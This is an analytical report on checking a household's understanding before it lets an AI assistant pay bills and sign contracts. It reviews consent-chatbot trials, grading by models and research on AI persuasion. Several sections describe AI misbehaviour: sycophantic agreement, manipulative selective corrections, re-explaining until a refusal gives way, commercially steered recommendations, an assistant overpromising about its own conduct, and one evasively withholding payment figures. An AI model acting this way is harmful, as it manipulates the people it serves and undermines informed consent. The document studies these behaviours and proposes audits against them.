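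Stopping the assistant immediately can leave a task half finished. If it has signed with a new supplier but hasn't cancelled the old one, the family will pay for both. The button should show any unfinished tasks and let the family choose which to complete. Afterwards it should list what it couldn't undo, such as a supplier that hasn't replied or a contract that is already binding.

### Counting the household's prompts

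Suppose the household's mandate expires every six months. The assistant must also ask before it uses a new tool, pays a bill over $400, signs a contract that commits the family to more than $400 in total, uses information for a new purpose, or switches to a new model. The table shows the number of prompts in a hypothetical year.

| Event | What happens | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The mandate comes up for renewal twice | 2 |
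| New tool | The assistant wants to log in to the water company's website | 1 |
| Higher spending | Three large bills and two new contracts | 5 |
| Different purpose | It offers to use old bills for a tax return | 1 |
| New model | The provider replaces the model every three months | 4 |
| **Total** | | **13** |

The household gets 13 prompts a year, or one every four weeks. If it had to approve every payment on its 12 monthly bills and both contracts, it would get 146. People read familiar prompts less carefully, so the household is more likely to notice the exit fee among 13 prompts than among 146.

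The total depends heavily on the household's thresholds. Suppose the assistant also had to ask whenever a bill was higher than the month before. If eight of the twelve monthly bills vary and each rises half the time, that adds 48 prompts a year (8 × 12 × 0.5), for a total of about 61. Many of these would be due only to colder weather.

The two contract prompts are probably the most useful, because they can show the exit fee and ask whether the family expects to move within the year. The four about new models are the least useful if they only give a version number, which the household cannot judge. The provider could instead test both versions and report, for example, that the new one switches supplier after a price rise in 60 of 100 test cases, up from 40. It could then ask for renewed consent only when this figure changes by more than an agreed amount.

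Even a good rule misses some harm. A $400 threshold would miss the water company's $120 overcharge if the total bill stayed under $400. A regular report of what the assistant has done could reveal the overcharge, but it would have to arrive within the 30 days the family has to dispute the bill. If payment is due 14 days after the bill arrives, a monthly list of payments might not reach them until day 44. A report sent every two weeks that lists bills when they arrive rather than when they are paid would reach them by day 14. It should mark unusual amounts and show which contracts are running, when they end and which companies have received the family's data.

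These accounts require no decision, so they don't add to the 13 prompts, but the household may leave many of the accounts unopened. The first one should come with a simple way to change the mandate, since most CHRIS participants who changed their minds did so within the first few weeks.

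## An AI assistant that explains a handover and checks understanding

The assistant that reports to the household every two weeks could also explain the mandate before it takes effect and check that the family understands it. It could do this at any hour and might save the provider most of the 400 hours staff would need to check 10,000 households by phone. Researchers tested machines in this role before modern language models existed, mostly for consent to medical treatment or research.

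### Early consent chatbots

Bickmore and colleagues (2009) tested a computer character that explained a consent form, in a simulated consent process with only 18 healthy volunteers. According to Nishimura and colleagues, understanding was 42 percent with the character's explanation and 39 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In related work by Bickmore's group, people were more satisfied when the character adjusted its explanation to what they already knew, but they could not ask it questions in their own words.

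Rumi, a later chatbot described in *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023), could answer such questions. It combined scripted rules with AI components that interpreted what people typed. Rumi took participants through the consent form section by section, answered their questions and recorded their decision. The researchers compared it with an ordinary online form among 238 people joining a survey about problematic social media use. Those who used Rumi recalled and understood more of the form. They also felt on more equal terms with the researchers, which seemed to improve the quality of their survey answers.

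An ordinary online form is easy to improve on. Xiao and colleagues cite a study in which 65 percent of people spent less than 30 seconds on an online consent form of more than 800 words. A chatbot that presents the same form in pieces slows people down, which alone could explain some of the gain. The experiment tested Rumi as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the slower pace from that of the answers. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* describes an earlier test by Schmidlen and colleagues, in which users of a rule-based chatbot particularly liked controlling the pace and the amount of detail.

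### Trials with language models

*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published up to early 2025. In most, researchers assessed text that a model had written. Only five used AI in the consent process itself, including randomized trials by Aydin, Chung and Gan and their colleagues.

| Trial | Use of the language model | Results, compared with ordinary consent |
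|---|---|---|
| Aydin (2023), Turkey | Patients asked it about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries | Better understanding of the risks, similar satisfaction |
| Chung (2024), Canada | Patients used it before a vasectomy consultation | Clinicians rated patients' understanding at 8.8 instead of 6.7, and consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6 |
| Gan (2025), China | It assisted with consent to a knee replacement | Lower anxiety and greater satisfaction |

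Only Aydin's result is about what patients themselves understood. Chung's depends on clinicians' impressions, and a patient who has already asked the basic questions may sound better informed than they are. Gan's patients were calmer, which is good, but people might also be calmer if they took in less about the risks. Patients and staff knew who had used the AI, and the reviewers had some concerns about bias in every part of the trials' design. The models were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed.

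In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent*, Teasdale, Mills and Costello (2024) had 86 people, some of them medical staff, talk to ChatGPT about having their tonsils removed. Dababneh and colleagues report that 71 percent felt sufficiently informed and 57 percent felt respected and would recommend the process. Nobody in the study was facing the operation, and how informed people feel is a poor measure of what they understand.

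Language models readily explain things but seldom check whether the user has understood. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* examined what several chatbots told people about common cancer operations. The only output that assessed understanding or invited questions was one of ChatGPT's six, which offered help with understanding a pathology result. A provider that wants its assistant to do teach-back will therefore have to design the conversation to include it.

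It will also have to decide which questions the assistant should decline. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes a research consent assistant that filters out unsuitable questions and answers the rest from approved documents. The researchers tested it on 100 questions it should refuse, such as misleading or ethically inappropriate ones, and 36 it should answer. It refused 97 of the 100 but answered only 25 of the 36, while GPT-4 without the filter refused 90 and answered all 36. The RESPECT assistant also avoided giving exact payment figures when asked what participants would earn. An assistant that was similarly evasive about an exit fee would be of little use to the household. So far only five research staff have rated RESPECT's answers, and Giorgi and colleagues caution that a system can perform well when tested alone without helping the people who use it.

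### How well a model grades an explanation

An assistant that asks the father to explain the mandate has to judge his answer. The closest evidence comes from a study of hospital discharge plans. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight AI models explained these plans to simulated patients. Another model played the patients, who varied in personality and level of education, in 320 cases. After each conversation, the simulated patient answered six open questions, and a third model graded the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

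To check the grader, the researchers compared it with physicians on 25 cases. They used a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between "correct" and "partly correct" as less serious than one between "correct" and "incorrect". Agreement between the grader and the physicians was 0.62, which is much better than chance but lower than the 0.82 between the physicians themselves. Kappa doesn't show whether the grader was too lenient or too strict. On a separate task, judging whether advice was harmful, the grader raised false alarms more often than it missed harm, but it may not have erred in the same direction when grading comprehension.

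The explanations were also incomplete. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered about 70 percent of the topics on a weighted checklist. That figure somewhat understates its coverage, because the checklist included surgical procedures even when the patient hadn't had one. GPT-5.5 almost never gave a wrong instruction, so its main weakness was omitting topics, which teach-back doesn't catch.

GPT-5.5's simulated patients scored 0.80 out of 1 on comprehension with a neutral personality and 0.53 with a distrustful one. If real people respond similarly, a household wary of the assistant could learn the least from it. But these patients were software and had the whole conversation available when they answered, so the scores are weak evidence of what a person would remember a week later.

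Writing the questions seems easier than grading the answers. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from cancer-trial consent forms. Its questions agreed with human annotations more than 85 percent of the time, and it made errors when it went beyond the source text. At 85 percent agreement, someone would still have to correct one or two questions in a ten-question check.

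Spoken answers add another source of error. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* cites word error rates of 10 to 15 percent for speech recognition in organized clinical conversations and describes this as good enough to assess comprehension. In a 20-word answer, that means two or three wrong words. The meaning usually survives, but if "can't cancel" becomes "can cancel", the assistant will correct a mistake the father never made. It should show him the transcript before grading his answer.

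### The Consent-GPT debate

The most developed case for letting AI conduct consent conversations comes from surgery. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) imagine a patient, Jane, who has agreed in principle with her doctor to be sterilized. Ordinarily, a junior doctor would then go through the details and ask her to sign. Instead, Jane puts her questions to an app in the weeks before the operation. Her doctor receives the transcript and briefly confirms her consent on the day.

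Allen and colleagues base much of their argument on how poorly consent is usually obtained. In a study they cite of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90 percent had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 73.3 percent had never taken consent with a senior colleague supervising. Patients often have this conversation on the morning of surgery, when it is late to change their minds. An app could give everyone the same information, allow far more time and keep a full record. Allen and colleagues think it would probably do better than junior doctors under the same conditions, and that doctors might have a duty to use it if evidence confirmed this.

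One concern is accuracy. In the sample conversation, the app lists infection and bleeding among the risks but doesn't mention pain after the operation until Jane complains that she wasn't told. Allen and colleagues reply that human doctors also leave things out, and that a transcript at least lets someone find the omission.

Responsibility is a harder problem. A junior doctor can recognize when a task is beyond them and call a senior colleague. Allen and colleagues accept that a language model can't assess its own abilities in this way or answer for its mistakes as a person can. They would keep the treating physician responsible and make developers share liability for faults in the software. Some courts might reject this arrangement. In *Shinal v Toms*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found that a neurosurgeon had not obtained valid consent because he had left part of the explanation to his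 physician's assistant.

The household has no surgeon to read the transcript, so the provider would have to name someone responsible for the explanation. The provider's assistant would also describe powers that it will use itself, whereas Jane's app has no part in the operation. This gives the provider a reason to steer the conversation towards consent. Finally, Allen and colleagues propose an app that mainly explains. They mention attention checks and follow-up questions but leave formal assessment of understanding to the surgeon or to later research.

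Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) studied public opinion in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* by showing 376 UK adults the same transcript of a conversation about gallbladder surgery. They told some participants that the patient had spoken to Consent-GPT, others that it was a junior doctor, and others that it was the surgeon.

| | Consent-GPT | Junior doctor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 87.6% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
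| Would be satisfied with the process | 59.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Justified to sue over a complication nobody had mentioned (median, 0 to 100) | 81 | 71 | 75 |

Most participants in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* accepted consent through the app as valid, but many would not have liked it, even though the app gave the patient two weeks to ask questions and the doctors gave ten minutes. On a separate question, participants rated their trust in doctors' medical advice at 8.4 out of 10 and in specialized medical AI at 4.1.

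Disclosure mattered far more than who had provided it. When the complication had been disclosed beforehand, the medians for suing fell to 20 for the app and 10 for each doctor. Participants were also told that the surgeon had checked the consent before operating, so the survey shows little about how people would judge an assistant working without such a check. It measured opinions in November 2024, and these may have shifted in either direction as people have used AI more.

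### A procedure for the household

The following procedure is a construction that combines techniques from the trials. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The assistant states one part of the mandate at a time, in wording that the provider's staff have approved. It takes the limits from the permissions that the bank and email provider hold.
2. It compares this option with the alternatives, such as drafting payments for the family to make or using the bank's automatic payments.
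3. It asks the person to predict what would happen in a situation that hasn't come up in the conversation.
4. If the prediction is wrong, it asks a simple recall question to find out whether the person has forgotten the term or hasn't applied it.
5. It explains that point in a different way and asks about another new situation. After three unsuccessful rounds, a member of staff takes over.
6. It records each question, the person's own words, the score, the number of corrections, and the versions of the mandate and the model.

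In an invented conversation, the assistant tells the mother that it may pay bills of up to $400 each and $2,000 a month in total. It adds that her bank could pay the regular bills automatically without access to her email, though the bank wouldn't look for cheaper suppliers. She prefers the assistant. It then asks her what happens if today is the 24th, it has already paid $1,900 this month, and a $160 home insurance bill is due on the 28th. "You pay it," she says. "It's under $400."

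Before correcting her, the assistant asks how much it may pay in total each month, and she immediately answers "$2,000". She remembers the limit but hasn't applied it, so the assistant works through the sum with her. $1,900 plus $160 is $2,060, which is over the limit, so the assistant couldn't pay the insurance. She would have to pay it herself or raise the limit.

In the second situation, the assistant has $250 left for the month, and a phone bill of $210 and a water bill of $90 arrive on the same day. "You can only pay one of them," she says, "so I'd have to pay the other. Which one would you pay?" The assistant tells her that the mandate doesn't settle this and asks whether she would like to set an order. She puts insurance first and water second.

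The record for this part reads "Monthly limit: correct in the second situation, after one correction. Priority of bills added at the customer's request. Contracts not yet checked." A record with only the word "understood" would omit the correction and imply that she had also understood the contracts. She also improved the mandate by asking a question, which a quiz with buttons would not have allowed.

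### Errors that an AI examiner can make

The assistant can look up its limits in the permission record, but it can only predict how it will use its discretion. If it had told the mother "I'd always pay the insurance first", the answer would have sounded sensible and she would probably have believed it, even though it was only a prediction. Judging by Pochampally's experiments, the assistant might also promise to check with the family more often than it will.

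If the mother then repeated that promise in the check, the assistant would mark her correct for a false belief it had given her. The consent chatbots provide no evidence of how often this would happen, because they described what surgeons or researchers would do, not what they would do themselves. The safest rule is for the assistant to describe its own behaviour only from test records, such as a record that it paid the insurance first in 83 of 100 test cases. Without such a record, it should tell her that it doesn't know what it would do.

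An examiner can also accept too little. Suppose the mother had answered the first question with "You'd sort it out within the limits". This mentions limits but not what would happen. A model that tends to agree with its user might praise the answer and move on, and a customer who wants to finish setting up the assistant is unlikely to object. Of the users Mittal and colleagues asked about excessive flattery from agents, most had encountered it. A strict scoring guide would help, such as one that gives full marks only if the customer says that the insurance stays unpaid and that the family has to act. The provider can measure the problem by giving the examiner a few hundred deliberately vague answers and counting how many pass.

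An error is hardest to detect when the assistant checking a person's understanding shares it. Suppose the assistant misreads an electricity contract as ending the exit fee after six months, when the fee applies for the whole year. It explains this to the father, who reasons correctly from what he was told that moving in month seven would cost nothing, and the assistant passes him. Without the conversation, he might have been unsure and looked up the terms.

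The grading in DischargeBench had the same potential weakness, because the model that graded the answers also wrote the reference answers from the discharge notes. If it misread a note, it could mark a correct answer as wrong or a wrong one as correct, and only an outside comparison, like the physicians' grading, could reveal the error.

### Fixed questions, a second examiner and human review

Staff can prevent some of these errors by writing the questions and model answers in advance and checking them against the mandate. Five situations for each of the six rows of the mandate label would make 30 questions, enough to give people a new case when they try again. Fixed answers would stop the assistant from inventing its own standard for the spending limits, but they would not cover an electricity contract that it finds three months later. Someone would have to verify that contract's exit fee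 separately, or the supplier would have to publish the fee in a form that software can read. Staff can't foresee every mistake, so the assistant should also ask people for an explanation in their own words.

A separate examining system could grade the mother's answers without seeing the assistant's explanation. It would see the mandate, the question and her reply, so a false promise about paying the insurance first would not influence its marking. A second examiner adds more when its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose 200 of 1,000 customers misunderstand exit fees and the first examiner misses 20 percent of them, so 40 pass when they shouldn't. A second examiner with the same miss rate would pass 8 of those 40 if its errors were unrelated to the first one's, but all 40 if it missed exactly the same people. Two models from the same company, or two that read the same inaccurate summary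 of a contract, could make many of the same mistakes.

Requiring both examiners to agree that a customer understands also makes more households waste an evening on another explanation they don't need. If each examiner wrongly fails 10 percent of the 800 customers who do understand the mandate, one examiner alone sends 80 of them back, while two whose errors are unrelated send back 152.

People can check both systems by reading a sample of the transcripts. Staff would need 15 hours to read 300 conversations that ended in a pass, at three minutes each. If 5 percent of the passes were wrong, they could expect to find about 15 errors. They would probably miss a rare error, since a sample of 300 has about a 26 percent chance of including one that affects one conversation in 1,000. Staff should therefore also read every conversation on which the two examiners disagreed. They should grade the answers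 before seeing the AI's score.

Dababneh and colleagues want a clinician to supervise the final consent conversation for every patient. A similar rule for every customer would bring back most of the 400 hours of phone calls that the assistant was meant to save. A provider could instead reserve the calls for customers who still have a gap in their understanding after three rounds, and for mandates with unusually large commitments.

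Sample reviews also come late, when some of the mandates are already in use. If reviewers discover in March that the assistant has been explaining exit fees wrongly since January, the provider needs to know who heard that explanation. A record of the questions, answers and model version would let the provider find those households and phone them before they move.

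## How checking understanding can turn into persuasion

An assistant that checks understanding can change a household's answer without saying anything false, because it chooses which risks to raise, which mistakes to correct and when to stop asking. A provider with good records can find the households that heard a false explanation of exit fees, but it is much harder to find those that heard only true statements, selected and worded to win their agreement.

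### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing people means giving them the facts that matter to a decision without favouring an answer. An assistant informs a family when it tells them that an electricity contract has a $150 exit fee and asks whether they expect to move within the year. Rational persuasion means arguing openly for one choice, with reasons the person can examine and reject. An example is "I'd take the tariff without the fee, because it costs only $60 more a year and you may move in the spring." Manipulation means bypassing a person's judgment, for example with an invented deadline or a true but misleading statement. "Very few of our customers ever pay an exit fee" may be accurate, but it is manipulative if the assistant uses it to calm a family that is about to move.

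Informing people and persuading them with reasons are both compatible with consent. An argument doesn't control someone who is free to reject it, so their consent still meets Faden and Beauchamp's condition of voluntariness. Manipulation controls people to varying degrees. A cheerful picture beside the "Allow" button probably leaves consent intact, while an invented deadline could easily undermine it.

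Nudges are harder to classify. *Nudging and Informed Consent* describes nudging as steering people's decisions to make them better off without taking away their freedom to choose. A surgeon who tells patients that 90 in 100 survive an operation gives the same information as one who says that 10 in 100 die, but the patients may decide differently. Some framing is unavoidable, since one fact has to come first. A rough test is whether the method would still work if the provider described it to the customer. An argument about exit fees would still work, but mentioning the savings first might not if the customer were told that this order gets more people to sign up. The test also applies when nobody at the provider intended to steer customers and the model learned to do so in training.

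### Steering a household with true statements

In the following invented conversation, the assistant says nothing false. It starts with the $400 limit on each bill, the $2,000 monthly limit and the "Stop assistant" button, all of which make the mandate sound safe. The exit fees and the lack of a cap on contract costs appear only on the label, which the family may not read.

The mother asks about electricity. The assistant tells her that the cheaper tariff "saves you $60 a year, with a fee only if you leave early". It could equally have told her that the tariff saves $5 a month and that leaving early costs $150, which is 30 months of savings. A family that stays gains $60, and a family that leaves after five months loses $125. If *p* is the chance of leaving then, the cheaper tariff is the better bet only when:

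60 × (1 − p) − 125 × p > 0

This holds when *p* is below about 32 percent. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither includes a question to the mother about how likely the family is to move.

She also wrongly thinks that the assistant takes a commission on every bill and that the family can leave any contract free of charge. The assistant corrects only the first mistake. Suppose 100 customers make both mistakes, and the assistant corrects 90 of the mistakes about commission but only 50 of those about leaving. The number of mistakes falls from 200 to 60, so comprehension scores improve considerably, but 50 of the remaining 60 mistakes make the mandate look better than it is.

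The father then correctly explains that if they moved in May, they might have to pay to end the contract. "That's right," the assistant replies, "but most families don't move in any given year, and you can stop me whenever you like." Only "That's right" is feedback on his answer. The rest is reassurance, which is more persuasive because it comes from the assistant judging his answer. It could also revive his old belief that stopping the assistant ends the contract.

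Suppose a user understands the terms but doesn't want the assistant to sign contracts. If the software has only two outcomes, "understood", which leads to the approval button, and "not yet understood", which leads to another explanation, it will treat his refusal as a gap in his understanding and explain the limits again. If each further round persuades 20 percent of the people who are still refusing, 67 percent of those who first refused will have agreed after five rounds (1 − 0.8⁵), without learning anything new. The software therefore needs to accept "understood and declined" as an answer that ends the conversation, and to let people ask for a smaller mandate.

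### Talking oneself into a mandate

Teach-back can move people towards a case by having them state it in their own words, a risk that a printed label doesn't carry. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarizes two experiments by Janis and King (1954, 1956) in which people improvised a speech in favour of a view they disagreed with. The speakers' private opinions shifted towards the view they had argued for, and further than those of people who only listened to the speech or read out a prepared one.

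Higgins and Rholes (1978) found a related effect on memory. In the standard design (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021), participants read that a man called Michael rarely changes his mind, even when he should, which could make him seem either persistent or stubborn. They learn that a listener likes or dislikes Michael, then describe him to that listener. People tend to slant their description to suit the listener, and their later memory of the original text is slanted the same way. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) note that in the 1978 study the effect disappeared when people expected to describe the man but never did, so producing the description seems to matter.

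Later experiments have reproduced the memory effect and found limits to it. Higgins now attributes it to people's wish to share a view of the world with their listener. Consistent with this, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found no effect in *Adjusting shared reality* when the listener belonged to another social group and an experimenter, rather than the listener, reported that the message had got through. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, only people with a desirable listener slanted their message. It is unclear whether an AI assistant counts as a desirable listener, though a warm manner and frequent praise would presumably help.

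Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the idea behind Janis and King's work on a much larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees, while others wrote about unrelated policies. Support for the unpopular policy rose by 1.00 point among those who had argued for it and by 0.47 points among the others, a standardized difference of 0.31. Most students still opposed the policy afterward.

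The replication also contradicted the long-standing theory that people change their minds mainly when they feel free to refuse the task. The experimenters reminded some students that writing was voluntary and had them sign a form about it. These students felt freer, but their attitudes shifted no more than those of students who were told to write. Vaidis and colleagues consider it plausible that students persuaded themselves by generating reasons, though their data can't confirm this. If something similar happens in teach-back, reminding the household that it can refuse won't prevent it.

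None of these experiments involved consent, so applying them to teach-back is an inference. Restating a term is also different from arguing for it. A father who explains that "we might have to pay to leave" is rehearsing a reason against the mandate, which could make him more cautious. The effect probably depends largely on the question. He would have to argue for the mandate to answer "Tell me how I'll help your family," but raise an objection to answer "Tell me what could go wrong if you move." A fair check would include both questions and vary their order between customers.

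### How persuasive AI models are

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted them 52 percent more. So an assistant that discusses a mandate can probably influence a household more than a label can.

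Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one point on a 100-point scale, and using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Instructions mattered more, as models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

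In one of the training methods, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, they used it to choose from at least 12 replies the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a far larger commercial model. A provider might select replies in much the same way, without meaning to persuade anyone, if it scored explanations by how many customers then pressed "Allow".

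AI models also persuade people better than skilled humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and offered cash prizes to the best performers. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

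| Human persuaders | Average shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21 pence.

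The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers slowed a model down and held it to about the debaters' length, it made around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Listeners' suspicion that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

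This is awkward for consent because an explainer has to supply facts, and supplying many facts persuades people. An assistant could make 30 accurate claims for a mandate and two against it and still pass a fact-check.

The experiments probably overstate what an ordinary explanation would do, because the researchers had instructed the models to persuade, participants were paid, and no one was giving an AI control of a bank account. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But this fading doesn't help much with a mandate, which can outlast the persuasion that led to it. A household that an assistant won over in January may have lost its enthusiasm by June, with half of a one-year electricity contract left.

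### Pleasing the customer and serving the provider

An assistant can steer people without being told to persuade them, by agreeing with them too readily (sycophancy). *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might weaken a person's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and lifestyle. In some severe cases, Claude emphatically agreed with users' theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

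Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The analysis measured potential for harm rather than harm itself, and it doesn't show that the harm caused the approval. The finding is still a reason not to judge consent conversations by customer ratings. A customer in a hurry may be happiest with an assistant that gives her an answer to repeat, but the recorded words would then be the assistant's and would show little about what she understood.

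A provider's interests can influence what a chatbot says more than its tendency to please the user does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

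| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

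Placing sponsored books first made little difference, so the effect came mostly from what the chatbot said. With labels, the figure fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A notice that the provider earns more from larger mandates may therefore do little to protect a household that then discusses the mandate with the provider's assistant.

Satisfaction wouldn't reveal the steering either. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Once they learned which books were sponsored, only about 5 percentage points fewer kept theirs. That may mean the chatbot found them books they liked. People might also be more careful with control of a bank account, which matters much more than an e-book.

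The researchers told these chatbots to sell, so the experiment shows what a provider could do, not how often providers do it. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) look at the incentives. They discuss Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other retailers' websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. The brief doesn't show that the agent favours Amazon, but customers have no way to check. Genasci Smith, Wu and King argue that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. People who use an agent may never see the options it passed over.

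Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that build or deploy consumer agents, especially in areas such as finance and health. A company would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. In the United States, a draft bill from June 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would prohibit agents from benefiting at their users' expense, but its prospects are uncertain.

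Users can also partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products. A short counter-prompt from the user removed the effect in all twelve, except for harmful sponsored products. The household could ask for a table that compares the mandate with drafting and with the bank's automatic payments. But people who don't suspect steering have no reason to ask, so the assistant should show the table to everyone.

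### When an assistant should take a side

An assistant can sometimes make recommendations. Blumenthal-Barby, Cantor and colleagues (2013) argue in *Decision aids* that medical decision aids shouldn't always be balanced, despite standards calling for balance. Baylor College of Medicine's *'Nudge' can be ethical choice* reports their view that an aid may favour one option in some situations. One of their examples is early prostate cancer, which doctors can often monitor instead of treating at once. Medical News Today lists colorectal cancer screening as another.

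In the prostate example, doctors often don't offer monitoring, so a push towards it partly corrects a choice that was already skewed against it. By the same reasoning, an assistant could justifiably push a family to consider the bank's automatic payments, which the assistant's provider has reason to leave out. This reasoning gives much less support to pushing the family towards a larger mandate, which the provider already has a strong incentive to promote.

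An assistant that holds back a sound recommendation can also fail its principal. Suppose the mother asks which electricity tariff to choose, having already mentioned that the family will probably move in the spring. The assistant can work out from the prices and the exit fee that the cheaper tariff will probably cost her more overall. If it answers only that the decision is hers, she has to do a calculation that she got an assistant to avoid. Neutrality can also leave mistaken fears uncorrected, as when a customer refuses automatic payment of the water bill because she wrongly believes that the assistant takes a commission.

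How easily a recommendation can be justified depends largely on how good the evidence is and who gains from the advice. A doctor who recommends a screening test can cite studies of people who had it. An assistant that recommends a large mandate usually can't cite reliable figures on its own mistakes, and its provider profits if the customer agrees. Advice on two tariffs with known prices is much easier to justify, provided neither supplier pays the assistant's provider.

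If the assistant gives its opinion during the comprehension check, the customer may mistake it for one of the right answers. The assistant should finish the check first, then ask whether she wants a recommendation. If she does, it can give its reasons, the best reason against, and what the provider would earn from each choice. It should be as free to recommend starting with drafts only as to recommend going ahead.

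### Testing an assistant for steering

A customer who has been steered may still get every question right, so a provider has to look beyond comprehension scores. The provider can begin by counting the assistant's follow-up questions. If the assistant typically asks one more question after a "yes" and four more after a "no", it is treating refusal as a mistake. The assistant should probe both answers equally hard. It could ask a customer who accepts, "What would make you regret this?", and could ask a customer who declines, just once, "Is there a smaller mandate that would suit you?" Staff can also sort the customer mistakes that the assistant leaves uncorrected by whether they make the mandate look better or worse.

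An auditor could borrow the random sponsorship that Salvi and colleagues used. The assistant would advise the same 200 imaginary households twice, with only the option that earns the provider money changed. If it recommends the full mandate to 90 households when the provider gains nothing from it and to 130 when the provider does, the provider's gain is the likely reason. The auditor would have to run each version several times because models' answers vary. This test would miss a bias the assistant learned from sign-up rates in training, because that bias could appear in both versions.

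A provider could detect a bias the assistant has learned by comparing it with a neutral explanation. The provider would randomly assign customers to talk to the assistant or to read a plain text that an outside body had written and checked for balance, then ask everyone the same prediction questions. Suppose that among customers who answer every question correctly, 80 percent accept the mandate after talking to the assistant and 65 percent after reading the text. Measured understanding can't explain the 15-point gap, because it is the same in both groups.

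Because that comparison includes only customers with full marks, it can undo the random assignment. Customers who master a harder text may be unusually careful, and careful people may refuse more often. The provider should therefore also compare everyone it assigned, whatever their score. It could reduce the problem further by teaching both groups with the same neutral material until their scores match. The test would also need almost 1,400 customers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 65 and 70 percent acceptance.

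A gap doesn't by itself prove manipulation, because the assistant may have removed unfounded fears that the text didn't address. Knowing who the extra acceptances come from helps distinguish the two. The table gives invented results for two kinds of household.

| Household | Accept after the neutral text | Accept after talking to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to stay for years | 75% | 80% |
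| Expects to move within the year | 40% | 70% |

Here the assistant has had the most effect on families that expect to move, for whom the power to sign contracts is riskiest. If the large increase had been among families that expect to stay, the assistant might simply have explained the benefits better. The provider should ask families whether they expect to move before the explanation begins, since a persuasive conversation could change their answers.

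### Separating the explainer from the beneficiary

The most direct safeguard is to have the explanation come from someone who gains nothing from a "yes". A consumer organization or a public body could run the explaining assistant for a fixed fee, as could the household's bank if it had no stake in the result. Paying the outside explainer for each completed handover would give it the same incentive to persuade. Its assistant might also use the same underlying model as the provider and have the same tendencies, so it would need the same tests.

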